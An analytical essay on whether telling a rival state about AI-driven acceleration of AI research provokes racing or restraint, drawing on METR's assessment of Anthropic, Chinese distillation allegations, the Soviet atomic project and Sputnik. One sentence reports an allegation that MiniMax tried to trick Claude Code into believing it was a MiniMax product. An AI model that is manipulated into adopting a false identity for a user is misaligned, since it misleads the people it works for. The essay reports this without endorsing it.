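# Whether telling a rival state about AI acceleration provokes racing or restraint

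## What a warning of AI acceleration says, and how a rival could respond

AI acceleration is progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. If it begins in one country, the government there may learn of it before anyone abroad does, and must then decide whether to tell a rival state. The rival might respond with a faster and less careful programme of its own, or with theft or sabotage. The warning might also lead both governments to slow down. Nearly all the writing on this choice is about the United States telling China.

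A domestic warning exists when people in one country find that AI acceleration is under way there and their government accepts the finding. Disclosure means deliberately giving a rival government all or part of that warning. Leaks and demonstrations are not disclosures. A demonstration is a visible event that proves a capability, such as a satellite launch or the release of a new AI model, whether or not anyone announces it.

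### How AI speeds up AI research

AI companies improve their models partly by training them with more computing power, or compute, and partly by finding better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute. Researchers find these algorithms by thinking of a change, writing the code, running an experiment, reading the result and trying again. An AI system that can take over some of those steps speeds up the research, which leads sooner to a better AI system that can take over more of them.

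The speed-up in people's work has to be much larger than the speed-up in the models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why by working backwards from a doubled pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, provides convenient numbers. Suppose that in a normal year compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra similarly estimates that algorithmic progress has to run roughly 2 to 3 times as fast as before.

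Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour (L) and on compute for experiments (C). Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so research output is proportional to √(L × C). With no extra experiment compute, doubling output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She raises the nine to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and adds that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. The square root is a simplification. If labour had an exponent of one third instead of one half, tripling output would take 27 times the labour instead of nine.

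Whether the process feeds on itself is harder to tell. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his view only a little on the second, which a shortage of compute for experiments could weaken. Progress has doubled without hitting that limit, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but the limit could still appear later. Overall, he updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research fully, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence.

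The difference between those two claims matters a great deal to a government weighing a disclosure. A rival that believes the other side is moving twice as fast can hope to keep up by spending more. If it believes the other side is about to gain a permanent lead, it may fear a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position.

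### The evidence in November 2026

The best measurement of AI acceleration so far covers one company. Staff from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

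METR relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. It found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

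Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. People still do the central work. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is partly why Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the overall finding significant despite its limits.

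Those limits are considerable. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The tasks are also limited to those a program or a language model can grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

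Released models alone would be weaker evidence of acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a sceptic could read them as a single jump, with progress at its usual pace before and after. He thinks scores from Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading untenable, but foreign governments do not ordinarily see those scores.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could bring "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". The company evaluates AI research first, because acceleration there could quickly bring on all the other threats. It meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It can also meet the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant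 AI help and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. In that case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the most important qualification, which is that the company relied on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

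There is good reason to count expectations, because benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research behind them is over, as Zinner explains. Anthropic had admitted on 2 November that it had recognised a past acceleration only afterwards. A warning based on forecasts comes earlier, but outsiders have much less to check it against. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

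Even people with access to the private data disagree about the timing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner writes that METR calculated 1.97 from the private version, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, reads the November findings as showing that Anthropic has now crossed it. Assessments have also changed quickly. In May, METR (2026) still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, though it faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration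 short of full automation.

The case that Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025 is fairly strong, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. The factor of two is a central guess within a wide range, and the claim that the gains will compound is a forecast.

METR and Anthropic are private bodies, so their findings count as a domestic warning only once the US government accepts them, and officials need to see the evidence to do that. Chan and Huamani note that AI companies have supplied most of the detail about the technology and its risks. Mowshowitz backs a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

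### What a disclosure can contain

A government that warns a rival about AI acceleration must choose what to disclose. It can tell the rival that acceleration is happening, how fast it is, how the developers achieved it, and what the government intends to do about it.

The least a government could disclose is the bare fact of AI acceleration. Anthropic's statement of 10 November came close to that, because it gave a determination and hardly any numbers.

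Speed is a bigger disclosure because a rival can use it to work out how much time it has. Suppose a rival is one year behind and keeps to the old pace. After twelve months, it will be two years behind if the leader is moving twice as fast, but 1.3 years behind if the true factor is 1.3, and three years behind if it is 3. None of these factors would surprise METR, but the differences between them would matter a great deal to Beijing.

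Methods include which parts of the research AI now does, which changes to training worked and which bottlenecks remain. This is the content a rival could use directly, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". This problem is called an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from true information becoming known.

A warning can also state what the sender intends to do. Anthropic's policy is a small-scale example. It contains plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats, and commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A government could likewise add to its warning an offer to slow down if the rival does, or a threat. If it adds neither, the rival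 will have to guess what the leader means to do with its lead, and is unlikely to guess generously.

A government can choose which of these details to share. For example, it could disclose its own intentions and that AI progress is accelerating, while keeping the methods secret and giving only a rough idea of the speed.

### What the rival could do

The rival government can ignore the news because it doesn't believe it, suspects a trick or has already allowed for it. It can race to catch up by spending more, moving faster or taking more risk because it believes it is behind. It can steal the methods or the trained models. It can launch a preventive attack, using sabotage or force to stop the other side from gaining a future advantage (often called preemption in debates about AI). Or it can show restraint by developing or using AI less aggressively than it could, most plausibly on condition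 that the sender does the same.

A large state would probably do several of these at once. Its diplomats could open talks about limits while its industrial planners order more chips and its intelligence service targets the sender's laboratories. A government that sincerely wants an agreement may still speed up its own programme, both in case the talks fail and to have something to give up in negotiations. Faster spending after a disclosure is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that the rival has rejected restraint.

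A state can respond dangerously even without hostile aims. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose that the US government, intending only defence, orders AI companies to guard their data centres like military sites and to use their best models to find holes in American computer networks. Chinese officials see that the programme is becoming more secretive and that the models could find holes in Chinese networks just as well. They take the same steps, American officials read those as preparation for an attack, and each country ends up more exposed than before, although neither planned to attack.

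A rival that nobody tells could also respond in any of these ways, so it would be a mistake to judge disclosure by whether the rival then races. Disclosure should be compared with the rival finding out later by other means, such as company filings, the press, spies or the release of a startling new model, because it is not realistic to expect that the rival would never find out. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and the Chinese technology site DoNews reported this the next day. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (the headline means that Anthropic may soon reach the threshold at which AI markedly accelerates research), also told Chinese readers that the company was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

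The harm from telling a rival is any racing, theft or attack that starts sooner, or turns out worse, than it would have if the rival had not been told. If Chinese leaders would have learned the same thing six months later and reacted the same way, disclosure brings that reaction forward by six months. If they would otherwise have learned it from a sudden model release, with no explanation or offer attached, telling them early might make their reaction milder.

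## What a warning adds to what the rival already knows, and whether it helps theft

How much a rival gains from a warning depends on what it already knows, and on whether it learns only that something is possible or also how to do it. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas for a better way to train AI systems, each idea takes a month to test, and at most one of them works. If one does, finding it will take five and a half months on average. News that a competitor has succeeded with one of the ten does not shorten that search if nobody says which, but it does keep the laboratory from giving up. Without the news, managers who started with even odds that one of the ideas would work would put the chance at 29% after six failures, and they might well cancel the project. Hints about method do shorten the search. If the laboratory learns at the start that three particular ideas are dead ends, the average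 drops to four months.

News without details matters most to a rival that doubts the goal, while the details are most useful to one already pursuing it. The Soviet atomic project is the best historical case for separating these effects, because Soviet leaders received news of the American bomb in many forms.

### An inference from missing articles

Physicists published about a hundred papers on nuclear fission in 1939, the year after its discovery, so the basic idea behind an atomic bomb was never secret. The Soviet physicist Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, argued from recent papers, most of them foreign, that a chain reaction was possible in uranium-235 or in natural uranium enriched with it. Soviet officials did not start a bomb project in response.

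American physicists had by then begun to hold back their fission papers. The restrictions outlasted the war. APS News (2024) recounts that in April 1946 the US Army was still only announcing that it wished to loosen them. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, saw some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from them. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb in secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research, according to Scientific Russia's article for the anniversary of his birth, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

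Flerov had a personal reason to notice the American silence. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and American physicists had not responded. Igor Golovin, who worked under the Soviet project's scientific leader, later said this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb was under way. Ptak, a science bookseller, quotes his remark from a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

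Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the spies' reports. Soviet intelligence had reported on British and American work soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg trace the Kremlin's new interest to those reports, which contradicted the earlier assumption that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. Flerov returned from the front only in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed his guess.

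The Soviet leadership knew for three years that its ally was attempting a bomb, but even the spies' reports did not persuade Stalin to race. The government restarted uranium research in September 1942 and soon put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. In the spring of 1944 his laboratory still had fewer than a hundred staff, while the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, employed more than 100,000 people. That September Kurchatov complained to Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief, that the Soviet effort was still far too small given what the spies were reporting.

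### What the spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American weapons. By June 1945 he had described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets in detail, including how explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sustains a runaway chain reaction. Theodore Hall, a young American at the same laboratory, independently gave the Soviets information, so their scientists could compare the two accounts.

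Some of this material was valuable because it could shorten the search for a workable method by ruling things out. Soviet physicists had favoured centrifuges for separating the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. When Kurchatov read the stolen British papers in March 1943, he learned that the British preferred to force uranium gas through porous barriers. The papers also drew his attention to plutonium as a second route to a bomb, one that avoided the separation problem.

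The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that spying had brought the Soviet programme forward by at least eighteen months. The historian David Holloway (1994), in *Stalin and the Bomb*, judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, instead of in 1949. Both estimates rest on guesses about how the programme would have gone without spying, but they roughly agree on the size of the effect, and no serious estimate puts it at ten years.

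The Soviets still needed four years to turn the stolen design into a bomb. Beria feared that the documents were a trap, and most of the scientists did not know about them, so teams repeated measurements and calculations that Americans had already made. The project was also short of uranium, which documents could not supply. Soviet search parties found about a hundred tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet weapon design, recalled Kurchatov saying that this find had saved about a year. If so, the uranium saved perhaps half as much time as all the spying.

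The Soviet Union also brought in German scientists. A CIA assessment credited them with greatly accelerating every part of the nuclear programme, partly by freeing Soviet scientists to concentrate on weapons. But Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, calls their role controversial and points out that Americans in the 1950s liked to picture the Russians as dependent on a few captured Germans. American estimates of how much China owes to copying may reflect a similar bias.

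In August 1949 the Soviets exploded a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. They already had ideas for a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but under Stalin it was safer to start with the one they knew would work. Fuchs had described the American design to them, and the American test in July 1945 had proved that it worked.

### Potsdam, Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

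On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, President Harry Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say that it was atomic. Stalin showed so little interest that Winston Churchill, watching from nearby, was sure Stalin had no idea what Truman was talking about. But Stalin already knew a good deal about the bomb project, and Fuchs had even told his Soviet contact in advance that a test was coming.

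Stalin already knew about the weapon, so Truman's remark gave him no new facts. Truman also made no proposal, although some American officials and scientists had wanted him to raise international control. Marshal Georgy Zhukov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin discussed the remark with his foreign minister that evening and said they would have to get Kurchatov to hurry. Zhukov published this more than twenty years later, so hindsight may have shaped the wording. If the account is right, though, Stalin took the remark as news about American intentions, because it showed that Truman did not mean to discuss the weapon with him.

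The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. On 12 August the US government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. According to the Nuclear Museum, it described the sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and the basic physics of fission and chain reactions. Smyth wrote that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed, and that he was writing the book for the engineers and scientists who could inform them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also wanted the book to set the limit of what anyone could say in public.

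Groves released the broad picture but held back the details. He let Smyth describe which methods of producing bomb material had worked, because he thought newspapers would soon piece that together anyway. Critics at the time argued that this revealed too much, because a country starting out needs to know which methods work, and its engineers will figure out the details as they go. For a rival that knew nothing, the critics were surely right. But the Soviet Union already had most of the broad picture from its spies, so the book largely confirmed what Kurchatov knew. This was still useful because Beria doubted the spies' documents and could now check them against an official American account. The book could also be given to engineers who weren't cleared to see the stolen papers. A state railway publisher in Moscow issued the Russian edition, *Atomnai︠a︡ ėnergii︠a︡ dli︠a︡ voennykh t︠s︡eleĭ*,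 in 1946.

One sentence in that edition shows how closely Soviet readers studied the text. The first American printing, of about a thousand copies, mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which some fission products absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction, had very nearly kept the Hanford reactors from working. Someone deleted the sentence before Princeton University Press published its edition in September 1945. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, yet they included the sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who compared the texts in 1948, concluded that a Soviet specialist had screened the book in great detail and that Americans could not hope that anything in it had escaped notice. The British edition had kept the sentence, so the translators may have found it there rather than by comparing the American printings.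 Either way, the deletion failed to hide a known obstacle from Soviet readers, and knowing about it would be very useful to anyone about to build a reactor.

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that put Beria in charge of a special committee with authority over all atomic energy work, and set up a new directorate to build the mines, plants and laboratories. He also told Beria to organise foreign intelligence work to get fuller technical and economic information about uranium and atomic bombs. Outsiders knew only the outline of this. Time magazine printed rumours that Stalin had told the physicist Peter Kapitsa to build whatever he needed and had given Lazar Kaganovich, the head of heavy industry, two years to produce a bomb. A crash programme had indeed begun, but the rumours were wrong about who was running it.

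Of all the news that reached Stalin, the destruction of Hiroshima most plausibly changed what he did. He had known for years that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and for about two months roughly how their plutonium design worked, yet his own project had stayed small. Within a fortnight of Hiroshima it became a national priority. The end of the war could also explain the timing. Germany had surrendered in May and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, so Stalin could spare the people and materials. In 1943 his country was too damaged by the war to build a plutonium complex like Hanford, however much its leaders believed their spies. Zhukov's story, if true, also means that Stalin had decided to speed up before the bomb fell. Hiroshima probably added urgency to a crash programme that the end of the war had made possible. Fuchs's information and the Smyth report did not cause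 Stalin's decision, but they helped his engineers carry it out.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Beijing today is closer to Stalin's position in July 1945 than to his position in 1941. METR's estimate of a doubled pace and Anthropic's statement that it has met its threshold are both public. An American official who told Chinese counterparts only that AI acceleration was under way would be repeating public information, although the US government's endorsement of it would be new. A Chinese analyst can dismiss a claim as marketing when it comes from a company about to sell shares. A formal warning from Washington would be harder to dismiss, though Washington has its own motives.

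To convince a sceptical rival, the Americans would have to show evidence, and the best evidence is what Anthropic redacted. According to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR had access to data on the main stages of training, the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but according to Bot Mutiny it could not describe some of what it saw, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

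A competitor would have reason to want all of these. An estimate of algorithmic progress, broken down by stage of training, would show where the large gains are and so where to assign researchers. Intermediate measures might show which numbers Anthropic watches during a training run to tell early whether a change is working, which would let a competitor stop failing experiments sooner. An account of bottlenecks, like the sentence about reactor poisoning, would warn readers of a problem before they ran into it. Forecasts would reveal less about method, but they would show how much time a competitor has.

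Anthropic has held to this position even with a friendly government. The British House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked for the full report in November 2026. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, dated 4 December, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf, saying the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that the case against publishing the report did not rule out sharing it confidentially, and asked for a private copy by 11 December.

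Byrne's distinction applies to briefings between governments, but it helps much less with a rival than with an ally. A British committee that receives a secret paper has no AI laboratory to pass it to and good reasons to keep its word. A Chinese ministry could pass the same paper to several laboratories, and its promise of confidentiality would be worth little. If Anthropic will not trust a committee of an allied parliament, it would fight hard to stop the US government from giving the evidence to Beijing.

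Still, Anthropic's redactions are a poor guide to what a government should withhold. The company wants to keep its methods from OpenAI and Google as much as from DeepSeek, but the US government would lose little if OpenAI learned them. Other leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, may already know some of the redacted material, in which case sharing it would reveal nothing new. A government could check by asking several companies separately which secrets they would mind losing. A fact of no commercial use to a competitor, such as the location of the computers on which the research depends, could also be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state.

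Redactions can give information away, as the missing journal articles did. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the redacted topics. This is honest, but a foreign intelligence service can use the table as a list of what to look for. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one, and an analyst in Beijing could conclude the same.

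A sender that handed over all its evidence could give away its methods and still fail to persuade the rival. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. If people who had months of access and could question staff were still unsure, a suspicious foreign government with only charts to go on would be unsure too.

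### Copying that needs no warning

The US government says Chinese developers are already copying American models on a large scale through distillation. In distillation, the copier sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, including any reasoning the model writes out, and trains its own model to respond the same way. The copier gets much of the stronger model's ability without learning how the original developer produced it.

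Three American security agencies made the accusation in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They describe a grey market of resellers, called "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. They also describe bulk purchases of premium subscriptions that whole teams share. They say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and makes their development much faster and cheaper.

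The accusation is detailed, but part of it cannot be right as written. The agencies state that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, and DeepSeek had first released R1 in January 2025. Perhaps the agencies conflated several versions of DeepSeek's models, or several years of activity. The error does not make the rest of the accusation false, but it is a reason to be careful with claims about how much copying contributed to any one model.

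The agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful technique in AI research, but they object to its large-scale, unauthorized use. They allege that the Chinese companies broke the American developers' terms of use and got around their regional restrictions.

No warning prompted this copying, however much the Chinese companies gained from it. They could already see that American models were better, and they could buy access to them. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so it cannot copy an unreleased model or reveal the research methods that produced it. This limit matters for AI acceleration because, if American companies keep their strongest systems for internal use, distillation will close less of the gap and conventional spying will become more attractive by comparison.

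A released model can still pass on some of the acceleration. The agencies report that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for its own software development and tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product. A Chinese laboratory that uses an American model to write and test its code gets AI help with AI research directly from the leader, without needing to know how the model was trained.

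### Does a warning tell spies where to look?

The worry that a formal warning would send intelligence services after the right people and files has some merit. Stalin did order more atomic espionage in his decree of 20 August 1945, although his spies were already inside Los Alamos. Intelligence chiefs argue about how to spend their budgets. If the United States officially said that automated research is now the main source of progress, officials in Beijing who want to go after research tools and training data instead of, say, chip designs could use that statement to win the argument.

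The reply to the worry that a warning would show a rival's spies where to look is that they already look there. Only a few American companies are at the front, everybody knows which ones, and they publish a good deal about what their models can do. Soviet intelligence had sources in the British atomic bomb project before the Manhattan Project had a name. The American agencies date the Chinese distillation campaigns to at least late 2024, well before METR measured any acceleration at Anthropic.

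The reply explains a state's choice of targets better than how hard it tries to reach them. Chinese intelligence would not need a warning to learn that Anthropic and OpenAI are worth spying on. A warning could persuade Chinese leaders to take bigger risks to get inside the companies, as Hiroshima did with Stalin, but a startling new model would do the same. A warning can also help spies by confirming what they have already stolen. Beria had good documents for years but did not trust them. The agencies now advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which gives Chinese developers a reason to fear, as Beria did, that the material is bait. If the US government then gave true figures in a briefing, Chinese analysts could use them to tell which stolen material was accurate.

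A rival also needs the means to use what it steals, and compute plays something like the part that uranium played for Kurchatov. Cotra makes the simplifying assumption that research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. On that assumption, a rival that copied all of the leader's automated researchers but had a quarter of the leader's experiment compute would do half as much research. Stolen methods might narrow the gap further by making each experiment more productive, but they would not close it by themselves.

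Telling a rival that AI progress is accelerating, and roughly how fast, carries almost no theft risk, because METR has already published both. Stating intentions carries none, since an engineer could use nothing in a promise to slow down on certain conditions. The risk begins when the sender explains why the pace has changed. Saying that AI now does more of the coding is harmless, since everyone in the field knows it. Saying which stage of training improved most, which promising approach failed, or what is holding the next model back could save a competitor months. The sender should also leave out the names of key researchers, which a foreign service could use to choose whom to recruit or hack. Code and trained models are the most valuable, but no warning needs to include them.

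Safety methods are harder to classify. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The paper suggests that the AI equivalent might be a technique that reliably reduces the risk of a system improving itself without human approval.

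Much AI safety work is hard to separate from work on capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues warn that some safety techniques also make models more capable, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. They think research on verification (ways to check what another party is doing with AI) and on shared protocols is better suited to cooperation between rivals. A US government that wanted to include something technical in its warning could start by proposing how each side might check the other's pace without seeing its methods.

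## How news of a rival's lead sets off catch-up racing

News of another country's lead can set off catch-up racing even when it reveals nothing useful about methods. The racing tends to build in stages. Leaders learn that they are behind but not by how much, and they plan for the worst because underestimating the gap seems more dangerous than overestimating it. Agencies, companies and politicians then present projects they already wanted funded as the answer to the emergency. The new programmes alarm the leading country, and its leaders react the same way.

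News of a rival's lead does not always set off a race to catch up. Stalin knew about the American bomb project for years but kept his own small until 1945. The United States did race to catch up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Soviet records that became available after 1991 show that something similar had already happened in Moscow.

### The announcements of 1955

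The United States and the Soviet Union both presented their satellites as contributions to the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. On 29 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower's press secretary announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the programme. Four days later, the Soviet scientist Leonid Sedov told reporters in Copenhagen to expect a Soviet satellite soon, although his government had not yet approved one.

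In April 1955 a Moscow newspaper reported that Sedov was heading a new commission on space travel. American newspapers and the CIA took notice, and the worry that the Soviets were racing to launch a satellite became one of the lesser reasons for the American decision to launch one. The Soviets had no such plan at the time. *Sputnik remembered* (Siddiqi, 2017) describes the commission as little more than a front that let scientists write articles about space.

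The American announcement had a much bigger effect in Moscow. Sergei Korolev, who was designing the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the R-7, had been asking since 1954 to put a satellite on it. He and some senior officials now wrote to the Soviet leaders that the country had to respond, and enclosed a folder of translated American press articles about the satellite programme. According to Siddiqi, the folder was decisive. The Politburo approved the project on 8 August, ten days after the announcement. Korolev planned to launch just before the Geophysical Year began, so that the Americans could not launch first.

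The American programme was moving much more slowly than Korolev feared. NASA's *Korolev and Freedom of Space* recounts that the government chose Vanguard, a rocket that existed only on paper, over an Army proposal based on an existing missile. By the spring of 1957, Vanguard's cost had risen from $20 million to $110 million, and Eisenhower was complaining that the scientists had "gold-plated" their instruments. He continued Vanguard largely because he had publicly promised a satellite.

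Korolev, meanwhile, was reacting to American satellite launches that never happened. In September 1956 the US Army tested a Jupiter C missile with a dummy upper stage full of sand. He received a garbled report that the test had been a failed attempt to launch a satellite. His own satellite, a 1.3-tonne scientific observatory, was running late, so he asked permission to launch two much simpler ones first and cited the supposed American attempt in his request. The government agreed in February 1957. The final launch date also came from a misreading, as Siddiqi recounts in *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*. Korolev learned that Americans would present a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" at a conference in Washington on 6 October, and feared they had timed it to coincide with a satellite launch. KGB officers told him they had not, but he still made his own launch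 two days earlier.

### The notices of 1957 and the shock of the launch

The Soviet Union gave plenty of public notice before launching its first satellite. In June 1957 the president of its Academy of Sciences wrote in a national newspaper that the launch would come within months, and the magazine *Radio* published the frequencies the satellite would use. In late August the state news agency announced a successful ICBM test. These hints got little attention in the West outside the intelligence agencies, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Preparing Sputnik for flight*.

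The agencies had mixed success. On 5 July the CIA warned Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, that a launch might come as early as 17 September, but the officials who heard this showed little interest. NSA's *Soviet Communications Journals as Sources of Intelligence*, an article for the agency's staff, admits that Americans had not read *Radio* carefully enough. If they had, they might have been ready for signals at about 20 and 40 megacycles instead of the agreed 108.

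Many Americans also doubted the missile announcement. The Soviet government had disclosed almost nothing about its missiles, so outsiders had little to check the claim against. The satellite was much harder to doubt because anyone with a suitable radio could hear it.

Within days of Sputnik's launch, Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, declared that the Soviets had "the ultimate weapon", a missile that could carry hydrogen bombs across oceans. NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air* describes how Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began planning a public investigation on the night of the launch. He saw an issue that mattered to the country and could also help his party and his career.

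Eisenhower was much calmer. Asked about national security on 9 October, he said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". But he also conceded that it proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets, and that this was important (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1957).

Eisenhower said much the same in private. The minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October record that the director of the CIA said Sputnik's launch had not been a surprise. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned against drawing American scientists into a race to do everything before the Russians. Eisenhower told the meeting to stand by the existing satellite plan. Quarles saw an advantage for the United States, because Sputnik had flown over nearly every country without a protest, which helped establish that satellites could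 pass freely overhead. The United States wanted that precedent for its future spy satellites.

Officials were a little more worried than they sounded. Quarles admitted to the council that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than he had thought, and Eisenhower had already asked for an Army rocket as a second way to launch a satellite. The administration's calm was still mostly genuine, but it didn't spread to the public, partly because officials could not explain all the reasons for it. Eisenhower could hardly tell worried voters that Sputnik had made it easier to spy on the Soviet Union. The National Council for the Social Studies notes that the record of a White House meeting on 8 October stayed secret until 1976.

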